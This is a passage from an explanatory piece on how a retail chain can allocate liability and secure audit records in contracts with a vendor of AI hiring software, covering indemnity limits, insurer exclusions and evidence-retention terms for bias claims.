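Even a full indemnity is worth no more than the software company can pay. If that company has €50,000 and no insurance, the chain still bears €150,000. Bauer reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which makes such a shortfall more likely. He also examines clauses in which a provider promises to pay more than the actual loss if it fails, to prove that its human backup is real. English courts may refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of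 human skill as such an interest, so relying on the clause is risky for now.

Terms on evidence may be easier to obtain than money. *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to require contractual assurances on discrimination and data transparency. The chain should also require the software company to record the model version and settings behind each score, keep those records for as long as an applicant can sue, and hand them over when one does. If the chain can then rerun the rejected application with the two-year gap removed, it can check whether the gap lowered the score. Without those records, the chain may have to pay the woman and be unable to prove to the software company that the software was at fault.
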